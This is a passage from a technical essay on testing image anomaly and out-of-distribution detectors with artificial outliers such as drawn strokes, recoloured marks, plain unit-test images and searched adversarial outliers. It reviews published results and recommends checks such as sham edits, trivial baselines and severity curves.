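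According to the abstract, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 31.5% higher on red ink than on black. The abstract doesn't specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the red-ink AUROC is the 0.77 in the table, the black-ink AUROC would be about 0.59 for a relative increase, or about 0.46, which is worse than guessing, for a difference in percentage points.

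Across the two sets of real marks, ink and charts, the average drop from similar to dissimilar colours was 0.071 for feature-based detectors and 0.015 for confidence-based ones. For the 17 feature-based detectors, the drop was much larger on ink, averaging about 0.12, than on charts, where it averaged about 0.02. Anthony and colleagues had left out charts covering more than a tenth of the picture because detectors found those almost perfectly regardless of colour.

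The paper names only one of the 40 methods, DDPM-MSE, as having no drop in any of its three skin tests. This reconstruction method adds noise to an image, removes it with a trained network, and uses the squared difference between the result and the original as the score.

### What happens when the colour is an edit

Red marks might be easier to find for some reason other than their colour, such as their size or position. Anthony and colleagues tested this by recolouring the charts. They outlined each chart and added a constant to each colour channel, which changed the average colour but kept the texture. For example, the program turns a typical red chart, with RGB values (222, 52, 57), black by subtracting 156 from red and adding 9 to green and 3 to blue.

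Turning the red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 0.967 to 0.938. Giving the other charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. The charts kept their positions and shapes, so colour does affect this detector, though only slightly.

The same experiment allows a comparison more relevant to bias, because the recoloured charts are artificial, the originals are natural, and both come from the same photographs. The next table averages each detector's scores for similar and dissimilar charts, before and after the recolouring. ReAct and WeiPer are confidence-based, and Residual is feature-based.

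| Detector | Real charts | Recoloured charts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.51 | 0.73 | +0.21 |
| DICE | 0.58 | 0.73 | +0.15 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.96 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| KNN | 0.91 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
| WeiPer | 0.76 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| Residual | 0.93 | 0.69 | −0.24 |

For 23 of the 30 feature-based and confidence-based detectors, the average score differed by less than 0.05 between real and recoloured charts, so testing on recoloured charts would have been fairly accurate for most of them. But ReAct scored close to chance on the real charts and reasonably well on the recoloured ones, which is favourable bias. The recoloured charts made Residual look far worse than it was. WeiPer beat ReAct by 0.25 on the real charts but lost to it by 0.04 on the recoloured ones.

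I would not lean too hard on the extreme rows.

Anthony and colleagues don't explain these jumps in the study's main text, and their table may contain an error. They picked the best setting for each kind of mark separately, so the two scores in a row of the table may come from different versions of a detector. The edit also started from a real chart, whereas a stroke test adds a mark to a clean image.

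In another experiment, on chest X-rays, Anthony and colleagues did add artificial marks to clean images. The classifier had to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear as bright areas. They placed a plain square at a random position in each test image, covering 1% of it, and varied the square's brightness. The Mahalanobis score found bright squares more easily than dark ones, and its AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% from the brightest to the darkest.

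They then darkened the hearts in the training images, trained new classifiers and repeated the test. The detector now found dark squares more easily, and the AUROC dropped by 4.28% from the darkest squares to the brightest. Because only the hearts had changed, this is good evidence that the appearance of the object a classifier is trained to recognise can affect which marks a detector finds. The squares were useful as a controlled probe, but Anthony and colleagues say they were not meant to look realistic, and the X-rays had no natural marks to compare them with.

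### Why a bigger colour difference can count for less

Images that differ more from the training data are not always easier to detect, contrary to the usual assumption. One possible explanation is that the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features are from the average for a class, scales the distance in each direction by how much the training images vary in that direction.

Suppose the features of the training images have a standard deviation of 4 along one direction and 0.5 along another. A mark that shifts the features by 4 along the first direction adds (4/4)² = 1 to the squared distance, while one that shifts them by 2 along the second adds (2/0.5)² = 16. Even a drastic change of colour therefore adds little to the score if it mostly moves the features along directions in which ordinary images vary a lot.

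Anthony and colleagues checked whether colour behaves this way by measuring how well each of the main directions in the classifier's features separated similar from dissimilar marks. Directions with more variance tended to separate them better. The rank correlation was 0.47, a moderate association that doesn't prove the explanation.

A stronger test was to remove the five directions most sensitive to colour and score the images again. These directions were chosen using the charts, and the result was tested on ink. The gap between red and other inks narrowed for several feature-based detectors, but not all. This remedy requires examples of marks in different colours, which may not exist for an anomaly nobody has seen yet.

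Random colour changes during training were less reliable. With strong changes, KNN's gap between red and other inks fell from about 0.16 to 0.10, but the gap for CoP, another feature-based detector, grew from 0.06 to 0.10. DICE became much worse at finding red ink, and the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.5 percentage points.

### How much rests on 22 photographs

The large effect in the ink test depends on very few images. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* lists 1,481 photographs with only purple ink, 839 with only black, 22 with only green and 22 with only red. Anthony and colleagues trained 25 classifiers and found a highly significant difference between red and green ink (p = 3.28 × 10⁻⁶). But they tested all 25 on the same 22 photographs with red ink. The result therefore doesn't depend on how one classifier was trained,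 but another 22 red marks might give a different result.

With 22 outliers and thousands of inliers, an AUROC of 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.06, according to a standard approximation. The gap of 0.13 between red and other inks for the Mahalanobis score is therefore a little over two standard errors. This is reasonable evidence that there is an effect, but its size is poorly estimated.

There are many more charts, 947 in similar colours and 1,186 in dissimilar ones, and the effect is small for them. Two other types of network also showed a larger effect for ink than for charts. With VGG16, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.80 on red ink and 0.52 on other inks, but 0.744 and 0.741 on the two groups of charts. With a vision transformer, the figures were 0.79 and 0.69 for ink, and 0.915 and 0.912 for charts.

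A feature-based detector's scores also depend on which of the classifier's layers it reads. In some layers, red ink was no easier to find than purple or black. The Mahalanobis score had 66 layer options in the main network, and Anthony and colleagues reported the best one for each kind of mark. Because they chose the layer after seeing the results, the reported scores are closer to upper limits than to what a user should expect.

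The industrial results, from 18 pills and 16 metal nuts with ink on them, add little. On the nuts, the average distance from the metal's colour is 40.9 for blue ink and 45.1 for black, and the cutoff between similar and dissimilar colours is 42. The supplement labels blue as the similar colour in its list of distances but black in its results. The nut results can't be used as evidence for or against the effect until someone settles which label is right.

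### Choosing a colour for strokes

In these photographs, 98% of the images with a single ink colour have purple or black ink, but a tester imitating pen marks on skin might draw them in red because red is easy to see on a screen. If red strokes behaved like real red ink, the measured performance would be about 0.13 too high for the Mahalanobis score, about 0.16 too high for KNN and about 0.02 too low for DICE. Mahalanobis would also rank above DICE, although DICE performs better on the marks that doctors usually make.

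Random colours would reduce the problem in this case. If a program picks red, green and blue values uniformly, about 18% of the colours fall within 90 of the average lesion colour, the limit that Anthony and colleagues used for charts. If strokes in those colours behaved like red ink and the rest like other inks, the Mahalanobis score would reach about 0.66 on the strokes, compared with 0.64 on the real mixture. Copying the colours of real marks in their real proportions would remove the remaining difference, if the strokes differed from real ink only in colour.

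A black stroke contrasts strongly with light skin, so it is easy to detect for a detector that scores squared reconstruction error. The same stroke may be hard to detect for a feature-based detector attached to a lesion classifier. If a tester compares the two using only black strokes, the result depends partly on which detector the colour suits. Reporting separate scores for several colours would show this effect.

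It is less clear how far this applies to detectors trained only on normal images, which have no classifier for lesions or enlarged hearts. Among the five external methods, Anthony and colleagues found clear drops for Deep SVDD, a deep one-class method, but not for DDPM-MSE. A factory that uses a one-class detector should measure any effect of stroke colour on the score rather than assume that marks in the product's colour will be easy to detect.

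### Marks that make a classifier more confident

A mark can also cause a detector to miss an anomaly by raising the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, collected 250 skin photographs with grid rulers and 228 breast ultrasound images with written annotations. They made a second version of each image by covering the ruler or annotation with a patch from elsewhere in the image and smoothing the edges. Comparing the two versions showed how the mark affected the classifier.

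In some cases, the classifier was as confident about an image with a mark as about ordinary images. The mark may resemble a pattern that often appeared with a particular diagnosis in the training data, so an irrelevant line influences the classifier's diagnosis. Sometimes the diagnosis was right only because the mark was there.

This is bad for detectors that treat low confidence as the sign of an anomaly. The simplest of them, maximum class probability, uses the classifier's highest class probability as its confidence score. With ResNet18, it had an AUROC of 0.493 on the rulers, no better than guessing, and 0.558 on the annotations. The Mahalanobis score reached 0.769 on the rulers and 0.771 on the annotations.

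The order changed when Anthony and Kamnitsas measured how well each detector separated the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Maximum class probability scored 0.640 on the skin images and 0.663 on the ultrasound images, while the Mahalanobis score reached 0.621 and 0.527. They recommend using both kinds of detector together, since the Mahalanobis score is better at finding unfamiliar images and maximum class probability is better at finding mistakes. In their trial, combining them removed more of the misleading predictions but also rejected more images overall.

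The direction of the bias in a stroke test is hard to predict. A random scribble may look like nothing in the training data and lower the classifier's confidence, while a real ruler raises it. A confidence-based detector would then look better on scribbles than on rulers. A stroke that resembled a sign of disease would instead raise the classifier's confidence and make the detector look worse.

Few natural marks resemble stroke outliers as closely as grid rulers, which consist largely of thin straight lines. Anthony and Kamnitsas have published their images and masks of every ruler. Someone could draw lines of similar width, length and colour on the clean skin photographs, run the same 16 detectors with the same settings, and subtract the scores on real rulers from the scores on drawn ones. The difference would directly measure the favourable bias of a stroke test, though only for one kind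 of mark in one kind of image.

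## What artificial outliers can still establish

A stroke test can prove that a detector ignores thin marks, even if it overstates how many real scratches the detector will catch. This is possible because the tester knows exactly what makes each image anomalous. The tester can score the same photograph with and without the stroke, so any difference in score must come from the stroke or from traces of the editing program.

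Comparing each marked image with its source can also show why a detector misses a mark. In the earlier example of a faint stroke, the AUROC was only 0.58, but adding the stroke would still raise an image's score by about 0.6 on average. The detector's ordinary errors were hiding the stroke, so the developer should try to reduce them. If the score had not risen, the detector would probably have been copying the stroke into its reconstruction.

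The tester can also keep the photograph fixed and increase the stroke's contrast until the detector flags it. If the detector first flags the stroke at a contrast of 0.3, but the factory needs to catch scratches at 0.2, the detector will miss those scratches unless real ones have some other feature that makes them easier to find.

Natural outliers can be mislabelled. When a detector is tested on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 everyday classes, an outlier should contain no object from any of these classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the outlier collections that researchers use for this test, and excluded the unclear ones. Of the remaining images, 59.5% in Places, a collection of scenes, contained an object from one of the classes, compared with 25.6% in Textures and 2.5% in a collection of plants.

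These labelling errors in natural photographs bias the test against good detectors. In one photograph of an empty desert road, a strong classifier confidently recognised a pole, which is one of the 1,000 classes, and the test counted this as a missed outlier. A weaker classifier overlooked the pole and had low confidence, which the test counted as a correct detection. If the mislabelled images in Places score like typical inliers, even an ideal detector's expected AUROC is only about 0.70, by the formula given for invisible strokes.

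We can be certain of an artificial outlier's label only if the edit produces something the detector should flag. A plain black image, for example, can't contain an unnoticed pole. But a photograph of a dog with a line across it still contains a dog, so it would be an inlier under a definition based on what the image contains.

### Finding faults, choosing detectors and predicting performance

The outliers a tester needs depend heavily on whether the aim is to find a detector's faults, choose the better of two detectors, or estimate how many anomalies a detector will miss in use.

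To find a fault, the tester needs only one kind of image that the detector should flag but doesn't. It doesn't matter if the other test images are too easy, or if nobody knows how common the missed kind is. To choose between detectors, the tester needs outliers on which the detectors rank in the same order as they would on real anomalies, although the scores can be too high. To estimate performance in use, the tester needs accurate scores, so the outliers have to match real anomalies in difficulty and in the proportions of each kind.

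### Plain images that good detectors accept

Bitterwolf and colleagues use 17 sets of simple artificial images that they call unit tests, after the tests programmers use to check one small part of a program. The sets include plain black, white and grey images, stripes and several kinds of noise. Each set has 400 images, with sizes and file formats copied from random ImageNet photographs, which reduces the risk that a detector reacts to size or format instead of the picture. A detector fails a unit test if its FPR95 is above 10%.

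They also built NINCO, a set of 5,879 natural outliers in 64 classes, and inspected every image to confirm it contained no ImageNet-1K object. The table compares detectors attached to the same classifier, a ConvNeXt network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The percentages are FPR95, with NINCO's averaged over its 64 classes. ViM combines a classifier's features with its outputs, and cosine similarity compares the direction of an image's features with that of each class.

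| Detector | Natural outliers (NINCO) | Black | Random single colour | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 47.2% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% |
| ViM | 41.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.6% | 100% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Cosine similarity | 44.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ViM was the best of the four on natural outliers, but it accepted every black, white and grey image. A camera can produce a black image if it fails or something covers the lens, so this fault could easily matter in practice. A test with random colours would have missed it, because a randomly chosen colour is almost never pure black.

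Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on 26 networks. ViM, the Mahalanobis score and a variant of it each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the networks, while cosine similarity did so on only 7. The failures also depended on the network. With a pretrained vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score had the best NINCO results of any combination of detector and network, and it accepted no black, white or grey images. With the same network, ViM accepted all the white images, 46% of the grey ones and none of the black ones.

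Artificial outliers are therefore not always easier than natural ones. A detector that fails a unit test can still be useful. A developer could catch black frames with a simple brightness check and keep ViM for everything else. The unit test is valuable because it shows that the check is needed, which the results on natural images did not show.

Bitterwolf and colleagues keep the unit tests out of their averages and report the number of failures separately. If they had added the black images to NINCO as a 65th class, ViM's mean would have risen only from 41.5% to 42.4%.

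### Artificial images in a sorting machine

Results were similar with more recent detectors in a more industrial setting. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) collected over 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of object by photographing them as they fell through a prototype sorting machine. They trained classifiers on four groups of food, such as seven kinds of almond product, and tested 22 detectors on other foods, non-food objects such as glass and stones, unrelated photographs, and 25 kinds of artificial image.

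Sixteen of the artificial outlier types, including many of NINCO's unit tests, came from earlier work. Two of the new types resemble strokes and colour changes. The first, "random shapes", consists of a triangle, ellipse or other simple shape drawn in a random colour on a pure blue background that imitates the machine's blue backlight. The second, channel permutation, reorders the colour channels of normal images.

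The permutation also recolours the background. Four of the five possible new orders move the blue values to another channel, which turns the blue backdrop red or green, so a detector could flag most of these images without using the almond's colour. However, in a map of a wheat classifier's features, the permuted images lay close to the normal ones, while most other artificial images lay further away. Channel permutation may therefore be one of the harder kinds to detect, but Krumpl and colleagues report only an average over all 25 kinds, so its exact difficulty is unknown.

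The next table shows those averages for five detectors, over four food groups and two types of network. GRAM compares patterns of activity in several layers of the classifier with those for training images. The energy score is computed from all the classifier's outputs before they become probabilities.

| Detector | AUROC, other foods | AUROC, artificial | FPR95, other foods | FPR95, artificial |
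|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.881 | 0.999 | 35.7% | 0.4% |
| ViM | 0.855 | 0.964 | 45.4% | 14.1% |
| KNN | 0.843 | 0.940 | 43.8% | 20.3% |
| Maximum class probability | 0.799 | 0.777 | 68.8% | 62.4% |
| Energy | 0.776 | 0.693 | 59.8% | 53.8% |

The artificial images were harder than the other foods for 12 of the 22 detectors when measured by AUROC, but easier for 21 of the 22 when measured by FPR95. For maximum class probability and energy, which outliers are easier depends on the measure.

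This can happen if a detector tends to find nearly all or nearly none of the images of a given kind. Suppose half of the outliers score higher than every inlier and the other half score lower than every inlier. The AUROC is then 0.5 and the FPR95 is 50%. In the earlier example of strokes with a contrast of 0.2, the AUROC was much better (0.80) but the FPR95 was worse (67%). Outliers that look more normal than the inliers lower the AUROC sharply, but they affect the FPR95 no more than any other accepted outlier.

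Some artificial images scored as more normal than the inliers. One detector used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, without further training on the food photographs. On the almond task, its AUROC for artificial images was 0.096, so nearly all of them scored as more normal than the almonds. This is an extreme case, because CLIP identified the kind of almond correctly only 34.7% of the time, even after Krumpl and colleagues had improved its captions.

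A complete failure on one of the 25 kinds would add at most 4 percentage points to the average FPR95, so the average can hide it. ViM's 14.1% could mean that it accepted everything in three or four kinds, or that it missed a few images in most kinds. A developer would respond differently to each result, and separate figures for each kind, as in NINCO's unit tests, would show which had happened.

GRAM detected the artificial images almost perfectly but missed many real foreign objects. In the almond task, with one of the two networks, it accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts as normal. For a company that sorts almonds, those misses matter much more than the result on random noise. An easy artificial test can therefore give good evidence that a detector is faulty, but only weak evidence that it works.

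### Searching for the outliers a detector misses

A fixed set of artificial outliers can reveal only the faults that its makers thought to look for. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a program that searches for outliers that a particular detector accepts as inliers. The inliers were CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, and the outliers were photographs of house numbers (from SVHN) or celebrities' faces (from CelebA).

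One version of the search changes only colour. It has four settings, for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. For each house number, the program

1. picks some settings, alters the image and records the detector's score,
2. changes the settings slightly at random and scores the new version,
3. moves to the new settings if the score is lower, meaning that the image looks more normal to the detector,
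4. if the score is higher by an amount d, moves anyway with probability e^(−d),
5. repeats this for 2,000 steps and keeps the image with the lowest score.

The scores are scaled so that inlier scores have a standard deviation of 1. A move that raises the score by 1 therefore has a 37% chance of being accepted, and one that raises it by 3 has a 5% chance. Occasionally accepting a bad move stops the search from getting stuck. For example, if a slightly pinker image scores higher but a much pinker one scores far lower, a program that accepted only improvements would never reach the much pinker image.

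The program draws settings z from a distribution proportional to exp(−f(g(z))/T), where g(z) is the altered image, f is the detector's score, and T is a "temperature", set to 1 here. Low-scoring settings are more probable, so the search spends most of its time near them. The method needs only the detector's scores, so a tester can use it on a commercial detector without access to its code.

Other versions rotate, shift, resize and slant the image, or use a generative network to make new house numbers. The table gives AUROCs for three detectors on the original house numbers and on the worst images each search found. The CSI detector learns its features by comparing altered copies of images.

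| Detector | Original images | Colour search | Geometric search | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.484 | 0.747 | 0.169 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.953 | 0.751 | 0.620 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.940 | 0.893 |

The three detectors performed almost equally well on the original images. The colour search then reduced the Mahalanobis detector to chance, because the detector confidently accepted pink or cyan images. On faces, the same search reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.796 to 0.064. CSI's performance hardly changed on house numbers, and Yoon and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained with similar alterations. If so, CSI had the same advantage as a detector trained on the strokes used to test it, and its result is weaker evidence of how well it handles alterations not used in training.

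Protecting a detector against one kind of change did not protect it against others either. Yoon and colleagues tested three detectors designed to resist small, noise-like changes to an image. The geometric search still reduced their AUROCs on house numbers to between 0.565 and 0.753.

The search exaggerates how often a detector will fail, because it keeps only the worst result from thousands of attempts. Suppose a detector misses one random alteration in every thousand. In 2,000 independent attempts, the chance of finding at least one miss is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The search's attempts are not independent, but it is designed to find low scores, so it should often do better than random guessing. An AUROC of 0.484 on the resulting images proves that the detector has a blind spot but doesn't measure how often it will affect ordinary images. A developer who finds that a detector misses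 pink outliers still has to check whether pink outliers will occur in use.

A tester could search over strokes in the same way, by varying their position, angle, width and colour. This needs more care than Yoon and colleagues' experiment, because their source images were already outliers, and a house number remains an outlier whatever its colour. A stroke outlier starts from a normal image, so an unrestricted search would make the stroke invisible and count it as a missed outlier. The tester first has to set a minimum contrast and size, based on the faintest mark that matters.

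Images found by searching against one detector are also a poor basis for comparing detectors. Outlier exposure and CSI could each detect the worst images found for the other, but detectors built in similar ways tended to fail on the same images. A test made from one detector's worst images would therefore be unfair to that detector and probably to others like it. Running a separate search for each detector, with the same limits and number of steps, avoids this.

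### Choosing a detector without real anomalies

Artificial outliers would be very useful if they could at least identify the best detector. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* by choosing between detectors using artificial anomalies, then checking the choice against real images they had not used for the selection.

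The candidates were ten pretrained networks, each used in the same kind of detector, which compares a new image's features with those of the normal images and adds up the squared distances to the three closest. In 200 of the 329 tasks, one species of bird was normal and the other species were anomalies. Another 102 tasks did the same with flowers. The remaining 27 used industrial products, 15 from MVTec AD and 12 from VisA, both collections of photographs of sound and defective products.

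Fung and colleagues made artificial anomalies in two ways. CutPaste copies a random piece of a normal image and pastes it elsewhere in the same image. The other method uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, to combine the content of one normal photograph with the style of another. It makes 100 images from ten content photographs and ten style photographs. Neither method needs real anomalies or further training. Fung and colleagues set aside other normal images as inliers for the test.

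The table shows how often each method picked the network that was truly best. For comparison, it includes the rule of always picking the largest network, which uses no artificial images.

| Images | Tasks | Diffusion | CutPaste | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 109 | 62 | 32 |
| Flowers | 102 | 62 | 37 | 49 |
| MVTec AD | 15 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| VisA | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Testing with diffusion images worked well for birds and flowers, where it identified the best of ten networks more than half the time. On the 27 industrial products, it identified the best network twice, and testing with CutPaste did so three times. Random guessing would succeed about 2.7 times, and always choosing the largest network would have succeeded five times. Twenty-seven products are too few to separate these methods reliably, but the results give no evidence that either kind of artificial image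 helped to find the best network for factory defects.

Choosing the wrong network matters little if it is nearly as good as the best one. For birds, the networks picked with diffusion images had an average AUROC of 0.988, against 0.991 for the best possible choices and 0.982 for the largest network. The gain over the largest network was bigger when the only anomalies came from the species hardest to distinguish from the normal one. The averages were 0.737 with diffusion images, 0.653 with the largest network and 0.826 with the best choices.

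CutPaste picked the best network for birds almost twice as often as the rule of taking the largest, but its picks had a lower average AUROC (0.966 against 0.982), so its mistakes were evidently larger. On MVTec AD, diffusion (0.706) and CutPaste (0.717) both averaged lower than the largest network (0.733). On VisA, CutPaste did slightly better than the largest network, at 0.772 against 0.765, though the best choices would have reached 0.824.

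Fung and colleagues also ranked all ten networks by their average AUROC over the tasks in each collection. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For birds, the tau between the rankings on diffusion images and on real anomalies was 0.866, which means that 42 of the 45 pairs of networks were in the same order and 3 were reversed. With CutPaste, tau was 0.600. For the industrial collections, no correlation was statistically significant.

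A second experiment, with a detector based on CLIP, had a similar result. The detector compares an image with two captions, such as "a photo of a transistor" and "a photo of a transistor with defect". The wording affects the score, so Fung and colleagues used artificial anomalies to choose among ten versions of the captions. On MVTec AD, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.728 with the captions chosen using diffusion images and 0.746 with those chosen using CutPaste. The default wording did better than both, at 0.752.

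The kind of anomaly is one likely reason for the difference between birds and products. Another species differs from the normal one in many places, as does an image blended from two photographs. A bent pin on a circuit board changes only a small area. In feature maps for one example from each collection, real anomalies among the flowers lay near the diffusion images, while defects on a VisA circuit board lay near the CutPaste images and overlapped with normal boards. But selection using CutPaste images did not work well on VisA either, so a rough resemblance in features was not enough.

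A way of making artificial outliers that works well for one kind of image may also fail for another. Naval Marimont and Tarroni tuned their detector on artificial anomalies in abdominal scans, and it ranked lower on brain scans. A tester who wants to use strokes to choose a detector for metal parts should therefore look for a similar product with real defects, and check whether strokes rank the detectors in the same order as those defects do.

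### Whether realistic edits remove the bias

Generative models can make more natural-looking and more varied edits than strokes, but they don't necessarily solve the problem of bias.

Fung and colleagues' results give two reasons for doubt. Testing networks on their diffusion images, which have realistic textures and backgrounds, identified the best network for only 2 of the 27 products. The study also used completely realistic anomalies, which were real photographs of unrelated objects from the Tiny-ImageNet collection. Most of the networks separated these from the normal images almost perfectly, since a bus is far easier to detect than a bent pin. The networks' ranking on the photographs therefore had almost no correlation with their ranking on real anomalies.

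Generated images can also contain traces that people don't notice. In Fung and colleagues' tests, the diffusion anomalies all came from a generator, while the inliers were ordinary photographs. If the generator leaves a faint pattern or smooths fine detail, a detector may react to that. Passing some inliers through the generator without changing their content would be equivalent to a sham edit, but this is harder to do than with a program that draws lines.

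The diffusion method labels every output as an anomaly, but a blend of two normal albatrosses may look like a third normal albatross, which would make the label wrong. A program that draws strokes can compare the finished image with its source to check whether anything changed. This check doesn't help with blends because nearly every pixel changes, so only a person who knows albatrosses can judge whether the result is still normal.

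Even perfect images with perfect labels may lack variety. Yoon and colleagues trained their generator on house numbers, so it could recombine the digits' shapes and colours but had no examples of other outliers to learn from. Similarly, a generator trained on photographs of 50 scratches might make 10,000 convincing scratches but no dents. The extra images would reduce the random error in the AUROC for scratches but add no information about dents. Fung and colleagues' 100 images per task came from only 20 photographs, so they were less varied than 100 independent images would have been.

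Finally, a test set of realistic images can still contain fault types in unrealistic proportions. If a generator makes scratches and missing screws in equal numbers, but most real faults are missing screws, the AUROC will give scratches too much weight. The mix of severities has to match too, since a generator that makes only clear, typical scratches will leave out the faint ones that a detector is most likely to miss. A factory's repair records might supply these proportions, even if nobody photographed the faults.

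## How to check a test set and report the result

The first check of a test set uses no anomalies, only untouched inliers and sham edits, which are inliers put through the whole editing program without any visible change. The detector should score both groups alike. This check comes first because traces of the editing program can distort the results of most later checks.

### Sham edits

Suppose the tester has 1,000 inliers that the detector did not see in training. The program runs a random half of them through the pipeline with the stroke's opacity at zero, or the hue rotation at 0°, and saves them exactly as it saves the outliers. The tester then computes the AUROC with these sham edits in place of the outliers. If the detector does not react to any traces of the pipeline, the expected AUROC is 0.5, and with 500 images in each half it falls between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of such tests.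 With 50 in each half, the range is about 0.39 to 0.61, so the tester could miss a trace as strong as the JPEG compression in the earlier example.

If the AUROC is clearly above 0.5, the traces raise the anomaly score, and a stroke test made with this program will make the detector look better than it is. If the AUROC is clearly below 0.5, the traces lower the score, and the test will make the detector look worse. In either case, the tester can run the inliers through the same pipeline, so that both groups have the same traces, and repeat the check. Each detector needs its own sham test, because a trace that doesn't affect one detector may strongly affect another.

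The sham edit has to include every step of the real one. If a program returns the original file whenever there is nothing to draw, its sham edits will pass the check even though every real outlier carries traces of processing. A program that rejects faint strokes can also introduce bias, because it keeps more of the source images on which strokes show up well, such as pale ones, and a detector might react to the paleness. To find this bias, the tester can make sham edits from the source images it kept and compare them with randomly chosen inliers.

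Processing every test image the same way causes a different problem if the detector's training images were processed another way. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested a simple detector on five kinds of product from MVTec AD. It scores a photograph by its squared pixel distance from the closest normal photographs. They shrank the images with a crude method and then with a smoother one that avoids jagged edges. The detector missed 4% of defects with the first method and 26% with the second. Its F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. For PatchCore, a stronger detector that uses a pretrained network, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

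The second method produced better images, but it removed fine detail that had raised every image's anomaly score, so fewer defects reached the threshold. A sham test can't reveal this problem if the sham edits and the untouched inliers were both resized this way. The tester should therefore also make sure that the test images are processed the same way as the images the detector will receive in use.

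### Trivial detectors

Even a test without traces can be too easy if the visible change is obvious. To check this, the tester can run a trivial detector, a rule of one or two lines of code that measures one simple property. For strokes, the rule might count the places where neighbouring pixels differ sharply and score an image by how far its count is from the training average. A stroke of 3 by 20 pixels on a plain surface adds 46 such places, because its outline is 46 pixels long. For colour changes, the rule might measure how far an image's average colour is from the training average.

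If the edge count has an AUROC of 0.94 and the detector has 0.96, the test gives little evidence that the detector can do more than find edges. The detector may be much better than the edge count, but only a harder test can show it. If the edge count has an AUROC of 0.60, counting edges alone can't explain the detector's 0.96, although another shortcut might.

Some natural anomalies are also easy to find, like the bright brain lesions described earlier. If the tester has a few natural anomalies, they should run the trivial detector on those too. An edge count that scores 0.94 on strokes and 0.93 on real scratches suggests that the task itself is easy, and the factory may not need a more complicated detector. A score of 0.94 on strokes but only 0.60 on scratches means that the strokes are much too obvious.

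Simple rules have done well on established benchmarks. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined tests for detectors of unusual values in measurements taken over time. They called a problem trivial if one line of standard MATLAB code could solve it using only basic operations, such as averages and differences between successive values. In a widely used collection from Yahoo, 316 of the 367 series (86.1%) were trivial by this definition.

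Wu and Keogh searched for the best constants separately for each series, knowing the correct answers. Simple solutions therefore exist for 86.1% of the series, but a fixed rule chosen without the answers would probably solve fewer. For a fair comparison, a tester should set the trivial detector's constants using only training images.

Wu and Keogh also point out that a trivial solution doesn't make the more complicated methods useless. They imagine someone finding one line of code that perfectly separates photographs of two mosquito species. People would suspect that the code relied on something other than the mosquitoes, such as one species' photographs being JPEG files and the other's GIF files, and would want the original method retested with that difference removed.

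Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, found a similar problem in the large ADBench collection. They wrote a simple method called Quantiles, which scores each record by the share of its values that are among the lowest 5% or highest 5% of the training values for their column. Quantiles ranked second of five methods, behind a recent detector called DTE, and its differences from the other four were not statistically significant.

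This shows that a high average rank on ADBench is weak evidence that a method is sophisticated, though it doesn't prove that the five methods are equally good. Quantiles, for example, can't find an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because neither of the anomaly's coordinates is extreme. A stroke test could hide a similar weakness. If Quantiles were applied to the pixels of MNIST digits, a white stroke across the black margin would produce many extreme values, but a black stroke would produce almost none, because black is common at nearly every pixel.

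### Severity curves

If the trivial detector does almost as well as the real one, the tester can make the edits weaker or, better still, test a range of severities and plot the AUROC against them. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, recommend varying how closely the anomalies resemble normal data (which they call point difficulty), how common the anomalies are, how much they differ from one another, and how many irrelevant measurements the data contain.

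The program should use the same source images and stroke positions at each severity, so that only the severity changes. The curve should start near 0.5 at zero severity, which is the sham edit. If it has already reached 1 at the next point, the steps are too large to show where the detector starts to work. If it stays near 0.5 throughout, the detector either doesn't react to the strokes or reacts too weakly to distinguish the effect from ordinary variation. If the curve rises and then falls, the tester should check the images, because the largest strokes may have covered the object and left a plain surface that the detector can easily rebuild.

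When the curves of two detectors cross, the better choice depends on how severe the real faults are. Suppose a tester measures real scratches and finds that 60% change pixels by about 0.2 and 40% by about 0.3. In the earlier example with squared error, the AUROC was 0.80 at the first contrast and 0.97 at the second, so the expected AUROC on this mixture is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.97, or about 0.87. The tester can do the same calculation for the other detector and compare the results.

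### Held-out families of edits

A severity curve can still be too high if the developer used the same kind of edit to train or tune the detector. The developer needs to hold out a whole family of edits, not just new strokes drawn with the same program. A family includes all the edits that a detector could find in much the same way. Zigzags, dotted lines and straight lines belong together because they all add thin marks with sharp edges. Blanked-out and pasted patches probably belong together too, since Yoo and colleagues found that training on pasted patches helped a detector find blanked-out ones.

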